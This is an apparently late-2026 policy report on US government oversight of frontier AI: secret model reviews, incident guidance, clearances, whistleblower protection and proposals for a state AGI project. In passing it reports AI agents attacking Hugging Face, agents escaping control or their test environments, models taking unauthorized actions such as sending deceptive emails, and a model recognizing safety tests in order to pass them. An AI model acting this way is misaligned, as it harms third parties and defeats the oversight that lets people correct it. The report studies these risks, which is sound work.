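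They are right about June, when any lab that got such a request had just seen what could happen to Anthropic. It is harder to tell how much pressure remained by the autumn. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A strict licensing system would probably have slowed those releases, but outsiders don't know whether Google submitted the models for review.

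### The unpublished framework

The order's 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later a White House official said the voluntary framework was complete, but the White House would not disclose its contents or say who had seen it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On 4 August officials briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed basic matters that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether labs may share them with foreign governments.

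Most of what the public knows comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Various officials, rather than a single agency, conduct the review, so a lab may not know whose objection it has to answer.

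During the review, the developer would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who uses it, and limit its own employees' access. These rules could make the internal use of unreleased models less dangerous. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI was using internally. But none of the reported terms exempts safety researchers from the access limits. If the limits applied to them, they would lose access in the last weeks before release, when they most need to test the final version.

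Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testers learn more about what customers will get when the model is nearly finished. But by then the lab may already have used the model internally for months, and it is awkward to object so close to release.

Smaller labs had reason to complain, since they could not read terms that might affect their business. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that a company that had missed the briefing would have to decide whether to opt in without seeing the framework. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that some open-source developers feared customers would come to prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Others thought the exemption would help companies trying to catch up by leaving them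 with fewer obstacles.

The exemption also covers the Chinese open-weight models that most worry US officials, although a voluntary American review could hardly have applied to them anyway. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told the companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The government already had a civilian office for testing frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency within the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded the center as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025.

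In June 2026 the White House told the Center to stop publishing its evaluations, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), which relies on a Wall Street Journal report. The Standing credits the Center with more than forty evaluations and calls the instruction political suppression. The motive could also have been more ordinary, since the new executive order had just moved the most sensitive cyber testing into a classified process. Either way, outsiders lost an independent source of results to compare with the labs' own claims.

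Commerce officials had resisted giving the testing to intelligence agencies. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports their argument that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily and other countries would see American safety tests as a weapon. A foreign government has good reason to distrust a safety assessment from the NSA, whose job includes breaking into foreign networks.

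The Center continued to work with the NSA. On 16 October the Center, the NSA and CISA jointly published ten voluntary practices for labs whose AI agents escape control during training or testing. By then the Center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently because Trump had ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents.

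The guidance defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that undermine their operator's rules or safeguards. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that this excludes cases where an agent follows instructions planted by an attacker. The guidance also covers near misses. Under the guidance, labs should start or resume a risky training run only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk, and should preserve the model's weights and test environment after an incident for investigators to study.

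Under the last practice, labs would report incidents to the Center and the NSA, and tell the public as early as feasible "where appropriate", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. These rules are sensible and publicly available, but labs face no penalty under the guidance for ignoring them and decide for themselves when public disclosure is appropriate.

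### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. It commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), so a company that breaks the accord risks embarrassment but no legal penalty.

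Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton is a lawyer and former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission with no background in technology. The other members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The head of the Federal Trade Commission and Emil Michael, who had handled the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, are also members (Mint, *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*).

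The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do about them, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. It does not test models. Counting from the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027, so in December outsiders cannot yet judge the force by its work. The force is also meant to examine how companies report AI incidents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). It could recommend making the October practices compulsory.

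Clayton's own priority seems to be speed. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and argued that being first would make the country better able to deal with the dangers. Manhattan Project scientists heard much the same argument about Germany. The argument may be correct, but an official who believes it will find it hard to recommend a long delay for an American model.

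### Proposals for compulsory tests and delays

Several people want Congress to replace these arrangements with a law. Representative Lori Trahan is co-sponsoring the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would place frontier AI oversight under a civilian-led federal framework. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said he would welcome consistent federal safety requirements, according to *Should frontier AI development slow down?* in The Indian Express.

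Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the most specific proposal on 30 November, in the second part of his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He is mainly worried about AI that helps build its own successors. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a newly trained frontier model can help develop the next one, and to let a qualified agency extend the wait. He compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor, because it would keep the cycle from speeding up faster than people can study each new model.

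Anthropic already imposes a 14-day version on itself, with an exemption for safety research. It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

Amodei's waiting period would apply before a lab uses a model in its own research, whereas the June order covers the weeks before a model goes to outsiders. His version is better suited to dangers that arise inside a lab. It would also need inspectors who could see what the lab's models were working on, which would be much more intrusive than testing a finished product.

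According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei thinks the waiting period is one of five elements that a good law should contain at a minimum. Amodei also opposes a federal law that would broadly override state rules. thezvi doubts the optimism of Amodei's essay, particularly its assumption that careful operation and moderate caution can make the risks very small.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, who still advises him on AI, had attacked an earlier version of Amodei's ideas in August. Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind then supported an industry regulator that would test and approve models before release. Sacks called this a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait in line for driving licences. He predicted that models would wait for approval while China caught up, and that rules written with the leading labs would keep out their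 competitors (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026)). In June, after the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6, he had also warned that the country was endangering itself by abandoning a strategy of innovation.

His point about time is a serious objection to the November proposal too. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A wait of 60 to 90 days would be about 1.5 to 2 times as long, and it would recur with every new frontier model. But labs could keep selling the new model and do research with the old one during the wait, so they would lose less than the full period. A fixed legal limit would also avoid the open-ended queue that Sacks feared, unless the agency routinely extended it.

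Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei has a plan for controlling AI but none for controlling the officials who could stop it. The Fable 5 restriction strengthens this objection. A statute could help by listing the grounds for an extension and requiring written reasons. Anthropic couldn't count on either in June.

### Secrecy and the intelligence agencies

There are good reasons to keep some tests secret. A benchmark for hacking ability may contain working attacks or weaknesses that nobody has repaired, and criminals could use them. Developers could also train their models on published questions, which would make a high score poor evidence of ability. The NSA knows how foreign hackers work and which systems they are attacking, so it can write more realistic tests than a university could, provided it doesn't have to reveal how it knows.

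On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office issued a joint statement after AI companies told them about discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies disclosed the problem without naming the affected systems and said they saw no immediate, widespread threat. Naming the systems before engineers could repair them would have been reckless, but independent cryptographers have no way to check the agencies' assessment of the threat.

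The case for secrecy is much stronger for test questions and unrepaired weaknesses than for the threshold, the results or the rules of the framework. The UK AI Security Institute, also a government body, published an account of its own cyber tests in the summer. It reported that, with some safeguards switched off, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, such as sending deceptive emails. This gave researchers important information about both models without requiring the institute to publish instructions for an attack. NIST has also started a programme that tests models on hidden data, which protects the questions without necessarily classifying anything else.

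The main objection to putting the intelligence agencies in charge is that they normally work in secret, so they have little practice explaining themselves to the public. Trahan has argued that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned", as Nolan reported in August. The NSA does answer to inspectors general and to the intelligence committees of Congress, so her criticism is slightly too strong if it implies that nobody oversees the agency. But the committees do most of their work in private and have few staff who could judge an AI evaluation.

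The NSA also has a conflict of interest. According to the reports from June, it was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. It wants the best possible hacking model for itself, but it also judges how dangerous such models are in other people's hands. It may be too strict about public release, to preserve its own advantage, and too relaxed about government use. Nothing public shows that either has happened, but the Atomic Energy Commission's record is a reason to separate using such models from judging their danger. The NSA could supply the secret test material while a civilian office such as the Center ran the tests, set the threshold and published the scores.

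### What an outside researcher can check

A researcher without clearance can read the June order and the October practices, and can test any model on sale. After 1 July, for example, anyone with an account could see which cybersecurity questions Fable 5 refused or passed to the weaker model. Researchers can also compare the labs' system cards and incident reports with what the British institute publishes.

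Outsiders cannot find out where the NSA has set its threshold, or whether it treats companies alike. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* notes that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress, gives the Government Accountability Office no role, and offers no way to get the criteria or results through a freedom-of-information request. The labs could disclose their own models' results, but the order allows nondisclosure terms, and the NSA shares its assessments only "as appropriate".

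The order also doesn't require anyone to announce that a model is under review. If a lab postpones a launch, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the government found a danger, asked for more time or had nothing to do with it. If the launch goes ahead on schedule, they can't tell whether the model passed the classified tests or never underwent them.

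## Staff under security clearance: who could stay, publish and object

Two safety researchers at a frontier lab might work closely together testing models for deception. One came to the United States from India for her doctorate and became a US citizen three years ago. The other is Canadian. If the government classified their project, she could apply for a clearance, but he would probably have to stop working on it.

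### Citizenship and waiting times

Under a 1995 executive order, only US citizens are eligible for access to classified information, but an agency can make an exception if it has a compelling need for a foreigner's special expertise. The agency must be able to investigate the past ten years of the person's life, and it may share only what the United States would release to that person's government. Contractor employees granted an exception can see information only up to the Secret level, and no nuclear weapons data or intelligence. A Canadian might qualify for a narrow project, but a Chinese citizen almost certainly would not.

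The government used to be more flexible about citizenship. Enrico Fermi worked on the Manhattan Project for about two years before he became a US citizen in July 1944. A president could loosen the 1995 order without asking Congress, but security officials would probably object, and they could cite Klaus Fuchs, the German-born physicist who passed the project's secrets to the Soviet Union.

Investigators will ask whether anyone could put pressure on the researcher from India through her parents there. They will also ask about debts, foreign contacts and drug use, including cannabis use that is legal under California law. Foreign birth doesn't disqualify her, and neither does a second passport in itself.

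ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reports that contractors' employees now wait an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 days for Secret. The Top Secret figure consists of 20 days to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 for officials to decide. Older figures were lower partly because they covered only the fastest 90 percent of cases. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives 60 days for a Top Secret investigation when counted that way.

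If the 60-day and 97-day investigation figures described the same cases, the slowest tenth would have taken about 430 days on average, since (97 − 0.9 × 60) / 0.1 = 430. The populations differ, so this is only a rough guide. Someone with close family abroad is more likely than usual to be in the slowest tenth. GAO has also found errors in the statistics agencies use to oversee the process, and found that some of the time at the start of a case isn't measured.

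According to the Performance Accountability Council, about 80 percent of people begin work before the final decision, but only half of the agencies had supplied data, and the figure includes many jobs that need no access to secrets. Interim access usually doesn't extend to the most restricted programmes. People who already have a clearance can move much faster. The Defense Department accepts a transfer in about two days, so a lab that had cleared its safety team in advance could lose days instead of most of a year.

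### Pay and a hypothetical team of 100

The pay scale for most federal employees stops just short of $200,000 a year. Special authorities allow higher pay for a few technical posts, but frontier labs pay far more. The Wall Street Journal reported that stock awards at OpenAI averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. Conflict-of-interest law would also generally bar a federal employee from working on decisions that affect a company whose shares she holds.

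Scientists at contractor-operated laboratories work for the contractor, so the federal pay scale doesn't apply to them. The government caps the pay it will reimburse for each person, at roughly $670,000 in 2025, but agencies can make exceptions for scientists and engineers whose skills they need. The contractor can also add its own money. An AI lab that became a contractor could keep paying its staff well, though the government would have to accept that they earned far more than the officials supervising them.

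Nobody publishes the citizenship of frontier labs' safety teams. The best substitute is probably the think tank MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, based on papers from a leading AI conference in 2022. Among top-tier AI researchers at US institutions, 37 percent earned their first degree in the United States and 38 percent in China. The tracker covers AI research in general, and a first degree is an imperfect guide to citizenship because many immigrants naturalize later.

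Suppose a safety team of 100 has the same mix, all 37 members with American first degrees are citizens, and the government makes no exceptions for foreigners. Of the other 63, a tenth have naturalized in the low case below, a third in the middle case, and half in the high case. The remaining percentages are guesses.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizens in the team | 43 | 58 | 69 |
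| Citizens willing to apply for a clearance | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| Applicants who get one | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Cleared staff who accept the pay and conditions | 50% | 90% | 95% |
| **Researchers who remain** | **10** | **38** | **59** |

In the middle case, the citizenship rule removes 42 people, about twice as many as unwillingness, refusals and pay combined. If the government put the same team on federal salaries and this led half of the cleared staff to leave, 21 would remain instead of 38. Better pay would do little to retain the 42 people removed by the citizenship rule. The project could keep many of them only by making exceptions or leaving some of the safety work unclassified, such as research on models already on sale.

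Export controls like those on Fable 5 in June 2026 could also exclude foreign staff from work that nobody has classified.

### What employee protests reveal about willingness

The assumption that 80 percent of citizens would apply is hard to check because no government has made a frontier lab's staff this offer. The closest evidence is how technology workers have reacted to military contracts.

In April 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. The number of signatures later reached about 4,000, and about a dozen employees reportedly resigned. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It dropped that restriction in February 2025.

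Later protests had less effect. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. TIME reported that about 200 people at Google DeepMind, roughly 5 percent of its staff, signed a letter that year asking it to end its military contracts. In February 2026 hundreds of Google employees and dozens at OpenAI publicly supported Anthropic's two restrictions on military use. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March over the company's agreement with the Pentagon.

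Few people who sign protest letters resign. In the Maven case, about one person resigned for every 330 who signed. But Google gave in before most signatories had to decide whether to leave, so the ratio probably understates how many would have left. The protesters also objected mainly to weapons and surveillance. A researcher could oppose both and still want to test a government model for deception, perhaps more urgently than before.

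Some leading safety researchers have chosen to work for governments. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, and the UK institute hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In those jobs they could keep much of their contact with other researchers. Staff on a classified project would have to give up more, and their willingness to do so would depend heavily on whether they trusted the people running it. Researchers might also stay through an emergency and leave afterwards, as many did at Los Alamos after the war.

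### What a cleared researcher could publish

Suppose a researcher with a security clearance finds a test that shows when a model is hiding its abilities. At a private lab, her managers would decide whether she could publish it. In a classified project, a reviewer would also check her draft against a classification guide, which lists the facts about the project that are secret. If the guide covers "evaluation methods" in general, the reviewer has little choice but to stop the paper. Safety staff would therefore have more influence by helping to write the guide than by arguing about one paper at a time.

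People with access to the most sensitive intelligence also sign a lifelong agreement to submit related writing for review. They must submit a draft before showing it to anyone without the right clearance, so she couldn't ask her Canadian colleague to check her argument first.

Courts have strongly supported such agreements. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government did not claim in court that the book contained anything classified, but in 1980 the Supreme Court made him hand over his earnings from it. Five former officials later challenged the review system as vague and slow. They lost in an appeals court in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear their case in 2022.

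President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 in September 1985 in response to fears that the Soviet Union was exploiting open American science. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If the government needs to control federally funded fundamental research, it should classify the work rather than impose vaguer restrictions, unless a statute provides otherwise. Later administrations have reaffirmed the directive.

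The directive would probably protect a university group that studied deception in openly available models, but it would do much less for a researcher inside the project. The government can still classify fundamental research, which the directive defines as research whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly. That definition excludes proprietary research and product development. If frontier labs publish less of their safety work, it becomes harder to argue that this work is fundamental research.

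President Obama's Executive Order 13526 bans classifying information to hide lawbreaking or mistakes or to prevent embarrassment. It also bans classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. A cleared employee who thinks a document is wrongly classified may challenge the decision and appeal to an interagency panel, and the order forbids punishing her for doing so.

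This ban is weak because it depends on motive. A report on an AI agent that escaped its test environment might embarrass the project's director and also help a foreign hacker, and an official could honestly cite the hacker as the reason for keeping it secret. The order also gives outsiders no right they can enforce in court.

One accident case shows how far judges may defer to the government over secrecy. In 1948 a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment, and three of the victims' widows sued for the accident report. In 1953 the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it, though no judge had read it. After the report became public decades later, one victim's daughter found that it contained little about the equipment but described a failure to make required changes to the engines. The families went back to court and lost, because judges thought even those details could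 have been useful to an enemy in the early 1950s.

### The Oppenheimer hearing

An employer can also remove someone who objects by taking away their clearance. Robert Oppenheimer was a consultant to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) when it took away his clearance. In October 1949 he had chaired the advisory committee that recommended against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. President Truman ordered the work to proceed in January 1950, but Oppenheimer remained influential and made enemies, including Lewis Strauss, who became the AEC's chairman in 1953.

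That November, William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets while they investigated. The AEC's charges mostly concerned his ties to Communist friends and relatives, which the Army had known about when General Groves cleared him in 1943. One charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb.

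A three-member board heard the case over about four weeks in April and May 1954. Its members had studied Oppenheimer's FBI file beforehand, but his lawyers could not see it. The lawyers had no clearances, so they had to leave the room when witnesses discussed secrets. The FBI was listening to his conversations with them and passing information to Strauss. Edward Teller, who had long wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, testified that he would prefer to see the country's vital interests in other hands.

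The board found Oppenheimer loyal and discreet but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority held, among other things, that he should have supported the hydrogen bomb more enthusiastically once Truman had decided to pursue it. The AEC upheld the decision four to one on 29 June, a day before his contract was due to expire. It dropped the complaint about the hydrogen bomb and relied on his associations and what it called defects of character.

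There was some basis for concern about Oppenheimer's honesty. In 1943 he had given security officers a false account of an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union, partly to protect a friend. But the Atomic Energy Commission could have ended his access by letting his consulting contract lapse, and it very likely would not have held the hearing if he had supported the hydrogen bomb. Vannevar Bush, who had run wartime research for the government, warned the hearing board that it seemed to be trying a man for holding strong opinions.

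On 16 December 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision against Oppenheimer, who had died in 1967. She found that the AEC had broken its own rules and treated him unfairly, but she did not reinvestigate the charges.

Someone in Oppenheimer's position today would get a written explanation and a chance to appeal. A 2012 directive and a later statute also forbid agencies to withdraw a clearance as punishment for lawful whistleblowing. But since the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, courts have generally refused to judge whether an agency was right to deny a clearance. An agency could also remove a critic less visibly. Agencies now check cleared staff continuously, and ClearanceJobs reports that an unresolved alert can stop a person from moving to another programme, with no reliable deadline for resolving it.

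### Whistleblowers in classified work

Suppose the researcher finds that a model passed its safety tests only because it recognized them as tests, and her manager tells her to drop the matter. She can legally report this through several official channels, but her protection depends on who employs her and which agency runs the project.

As a civil servant outside the intelligence agencies, she could take classified evidence to an inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates reprisals against federal employees. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 would cover her, but it excludes the NSA and other intelligence agencies, whose staff have separate protections. They can complain to an inspector general and have an outside panel review the case, but their agency's head makes the final decision on a remedy.

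A 2013 law would protect a researcher employed by a contractor if she reported "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Hastings-Woodhouse points out that this standard is awkward for AI, because experts disagree widely about how likely a disaster is and when it might happen. The law also excludes contractors' work for intelligence agencies, which comes under weaker rules. The same researcher could therefore have better protection on an Energy Department project than on an NSA one.

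None of these laws protects her if she gives classified evidence to a journalist, to METR or to a former colleague without a clearance. The Espionage Act has no exception for disclosures in the public interest. She could resign, but she couldn't take what she knew to a new organisation the way Beth Barnes could when she left OpenAI and founded METR.

Official channels carry risks too. Thomas Drake, an NSA executive, helped the Pentagon's inspector general investigate waste in a surveillance programme, and later talked to a newspaper reporter. Prosecutors charged him in 2010 under the Espionage Act with keeping classified documents at home. They dropped those charges the next year, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour for misusing a computer. J. William Leonard, who had overseen the government's classification system, complained formally that one of the documents should never have been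 classified, but the government punished nobody for classifying it.

The problem for employees of private labs has instead been confidentiality agreements. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", that these agreements kept them silent. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because they cover illegal acts, and the risks that worried the signatories weren't illegal. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signatories, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company.

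Senator Chuck Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of federal law, a security lapse that could let someone steal an advanced model, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI. An employee fired for such a report could complain to the Labor Department and, if it did not decide within 180 days, sue and have a jury trial. If she won, she would get her job back with double back pay. Employers could not make workers sign these rights away.

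The U.S. Senate bill would fill a gap in protection at private labs, but it has no provision on classified information or clearances. It protects only "lawful" acts, so secrecy law would still limit what an employee with a clearance could report and to whom. If she were fired, a court could order the company to take her back, but the bill wouldn't restore the clearance she needs to do the job. The bill protects reports to managers, regulators, law enforcement and Congress, but not to an outside evaluator, so it would probably not have covered Tomek Korbak's conversations with METR, which he says OpenAI gave as its reason for firing him.

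Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, and the U.S. Senate referred it to its health and labour committee. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to its chairman in support. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). A California law in effect since January 2026 protects some lab employees who report catastrophic risks, but a state has little power over a federal project.

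### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's dissent process

A researcher may think her managers have made a technical mistake without wanting to accuse anyone of wrongdoing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the Atomic Energy Commission's licensing work, has a formal process for such disputes, called a Differing Professional Opinion. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends it as a model for a government AI project because it requires someone to resolve the disagreement, not just note it.

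Employees and contractors can use the process to challenge an established NRC position on a technical, legal or policy question. They challenge draft decisions through a separate procedure called non-concurrence. The process for established positions works roughly as follows.

1. The employee normally discusses the disagreement with a supervisor first. If that fails, she submits a written statement of the NRC's position, her own view, and what could happen if the NRC does not change course.
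2. The programme's manager checks that the dispute qualifies. An employee who fears reprisals can have a surrogate present the case for her.
3. A senior manager appoints a panel of three people with relevant expertise, preferably from outside her chain of command. She can propose candidates for one of the seats.
4. The panel meets her, agrees with her on a summary of her concerns, examines the evidence and writes a report with recommendations.
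5. The senior manager decides and explains the decision in writing. The employee can appeal to a higher official.
6. If she wants the case file made public, the NRC reviews it and can release it with sensitive details removed.

Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used this process in 2013. He argued that newly studied earthquake faults meant the plant was no longer operating within its licence, and that it should shut down until its owner showed that the equipment could withstand earthquakes on those faults. The panel disagreed, and he lost his appeal in September 2014. Unlike the AEC's cooling specialists in 1971, he got a reasoned answer from people who understood the question. But the plant ran throughout, and a panel that takes months would be too slow to stop a dangerous training run.

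Staff also seem afraid to use the process. In 2000 an audit by the NRC's inspector general found a strong perception among staff that filing a differing opinion would harm their careers. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a later survey of people who had formally objected. Three quarters reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63 percent felt that colleagues or managers had excluded them from work, and a quarter thought they had missed promotions. Only 32 percent said the NRC had fully considered their views before it decided.

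These figures may overstate retaliation, because people with a grievance may be more likely to answer such a survey, and someone who loses an argument may wrongly blame a bad review on it. But the inspector general substantiated several of the claims about poor reviews, and the NRC's own enforcement office acknowledged that the perception of retaliation can silence employees even when none has occurred.

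The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* cites surveys in which only 15 percent of NRC staff said they would be willing to raise a safety concern through the differing-opinion programme. The group has long criticized the NRC, but it fairly points out that the NRC has intervened at power plants where a smaller share of workers feared retaliation than at the NRC.

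In January 2018 the NRC circulated an internal study of reprisals, about 100 pages long. Renee Pedersen, who had managed the dissent programmes for many years, wrote it shortly before she retired. Lochbaum, then the Union of Concerned Scientists' nuclear safety expert, requested the study under the Freedom of Information Act and brought it to wider attention in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018). The NRC later revised the rules of the differing-opinion programme, partly in response to Pedersen's findings.

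An AI project could reduce the risk of retaliation against a researcher who objects by having someone other than her manager write her next performance review and by investigating any change made to her clearance soon after she objects. Keeping her anonymous would be harder. In a compartmentalized project, perhaps five people would know about a given test result, so anyone who described the problem on her behalf would reveal that one of those five had complained.

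## Proposals for a single government-run AGI project

As far as the public knows, no government runs a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at every kind of mental work. Since 2024 several people have argued for or against such a project, and one researcher has worked out in some detail how to make one safer.

### Aschenbrenner's case for state control

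OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, in April 2024. He said the company treated his request for outside experts' comments on a safety document as a leak, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay whose fourth chapter, *IV. The Project*, predicts that some form of government AGI project will be under way by 2027 or 2028.

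Aschenbrenner thinks the labs and the big cloud companies would merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture, which would work for the Defense Department much as Boeing does. He doesn't expect the military to employ the researchers directly, but he thinks a few hundred of them would move to a secure site.

His main argument is that a government project would better protect model weights from theft. Situational Awareness cites a security expert he consulted, who thought that China could probably still steal a lab's weights after an all-out private effort to protect them, and that only something like a government project could reduce the chance below 10 percent. Theft would also harm safety, because a country with a lead of one or two years has time to stop and study a worrying model, but a lead of one or two months probably isn't long enough.

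He also argues that no chief executive should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, whereas the labs' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". He expects the hardest safety decisions to resemble those made in war, and thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow for them. For example, a project might want to delay its next training run by three months because of ambiguous test results, just as spies report that China has stolen the current model.

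The argument about theft is the strongest, but some of the security Aschenbrenner wants would damage safety practice. Researchers would work in secure rooms under constant monitoring, with strict limits on what each could know and much less freedom to leave. Requiring several people to approve any code before it runs would help safety as well as security. But strictly limiting what each researcher knows could recreate the problem at Oak Ridge, where the people designing the storage rooms didn't know what made them dangerous. A project researcher who showed a classified safety document to outside experts, as Aschenbrenner says he did with an unclassified one, could go to prison.

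Narrower secrecy rules might avoid some of these problems. Aschenbrenner estimates that only dozens of people at a lab need to know the key details of a given breakthrough. The project could apply its strictest rules only to those details and let safety results circulate freely among its staff.

He admits that he isn't confident a government would be competent, and that hardly anyone has worked out how to organize the project. He suggests that the Senate confirm its key officials, but doesn't say who would employ the safety researchers or which outsiders could check their work.

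Kannegieter (2024) objected that Aschenbrenner's AGI timeline rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. So far, Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have done better than his political ones. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach found that by May 2026 most of the technical forecasts he examined had come true or were on track, but the labs had not merged and the government had not used the Defense Production Act to start a project. Aschenbrenner's deadline is still more than a year away.

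### The US-China commission's recommendation

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to advise it on the security implications of trade with China. The first recommendation in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report.

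The commission proposed that Congress let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the Defense Secretary give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating. This is the highest priority rating under the Defense Production Act, so suppliers would have to fill the project's orders before almost all others. The contracts would go to several companies, which might keep their own safety teams.

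The recommendation is only a few lines long and has no safety provision, though Congress could add one when it wrote the law. The stated goal would still be a problem, because a director who paused for six months to investigate a dangerous model would be failing at the task Congress had set. The Atomic Energy Commission faced a milder version of this conflict after 1954.

The Obsolete Newsletter's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* criticized the commission for calling for a militarized race on "threadbare evidence". The quality of that evidence also matters for safety. Hastings-Woodhouse, whose safety design for a government project was discussed earlier, notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed their haste on wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress. She proposes that a separate body track foreign projects, because a team that wants to go faster has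 a reason to exaggerate how close its rivals are.

### Public ownership in the 2026 debate

Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, wants the public to own AI because he distrusts its current owners. Many readers took his 30 October column as a call for a bailout. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) answered that the owners should get nothing for their companies. He regards control of AI as a question of sovereignty and sees the Defense Production Act as the way to take that control.

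The Act would be poorly suited to confiscating shares, since it doesn't mention equity, and the Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes. The safety researchers would lose their shares too, and many of them could find work elsewhere. Ackerman is right that private owners have a financial reason to tolerate risk. Public ownership could remove that reason, but a publicly owned lab would still need people who understood its models and someone with the authority to stop it.

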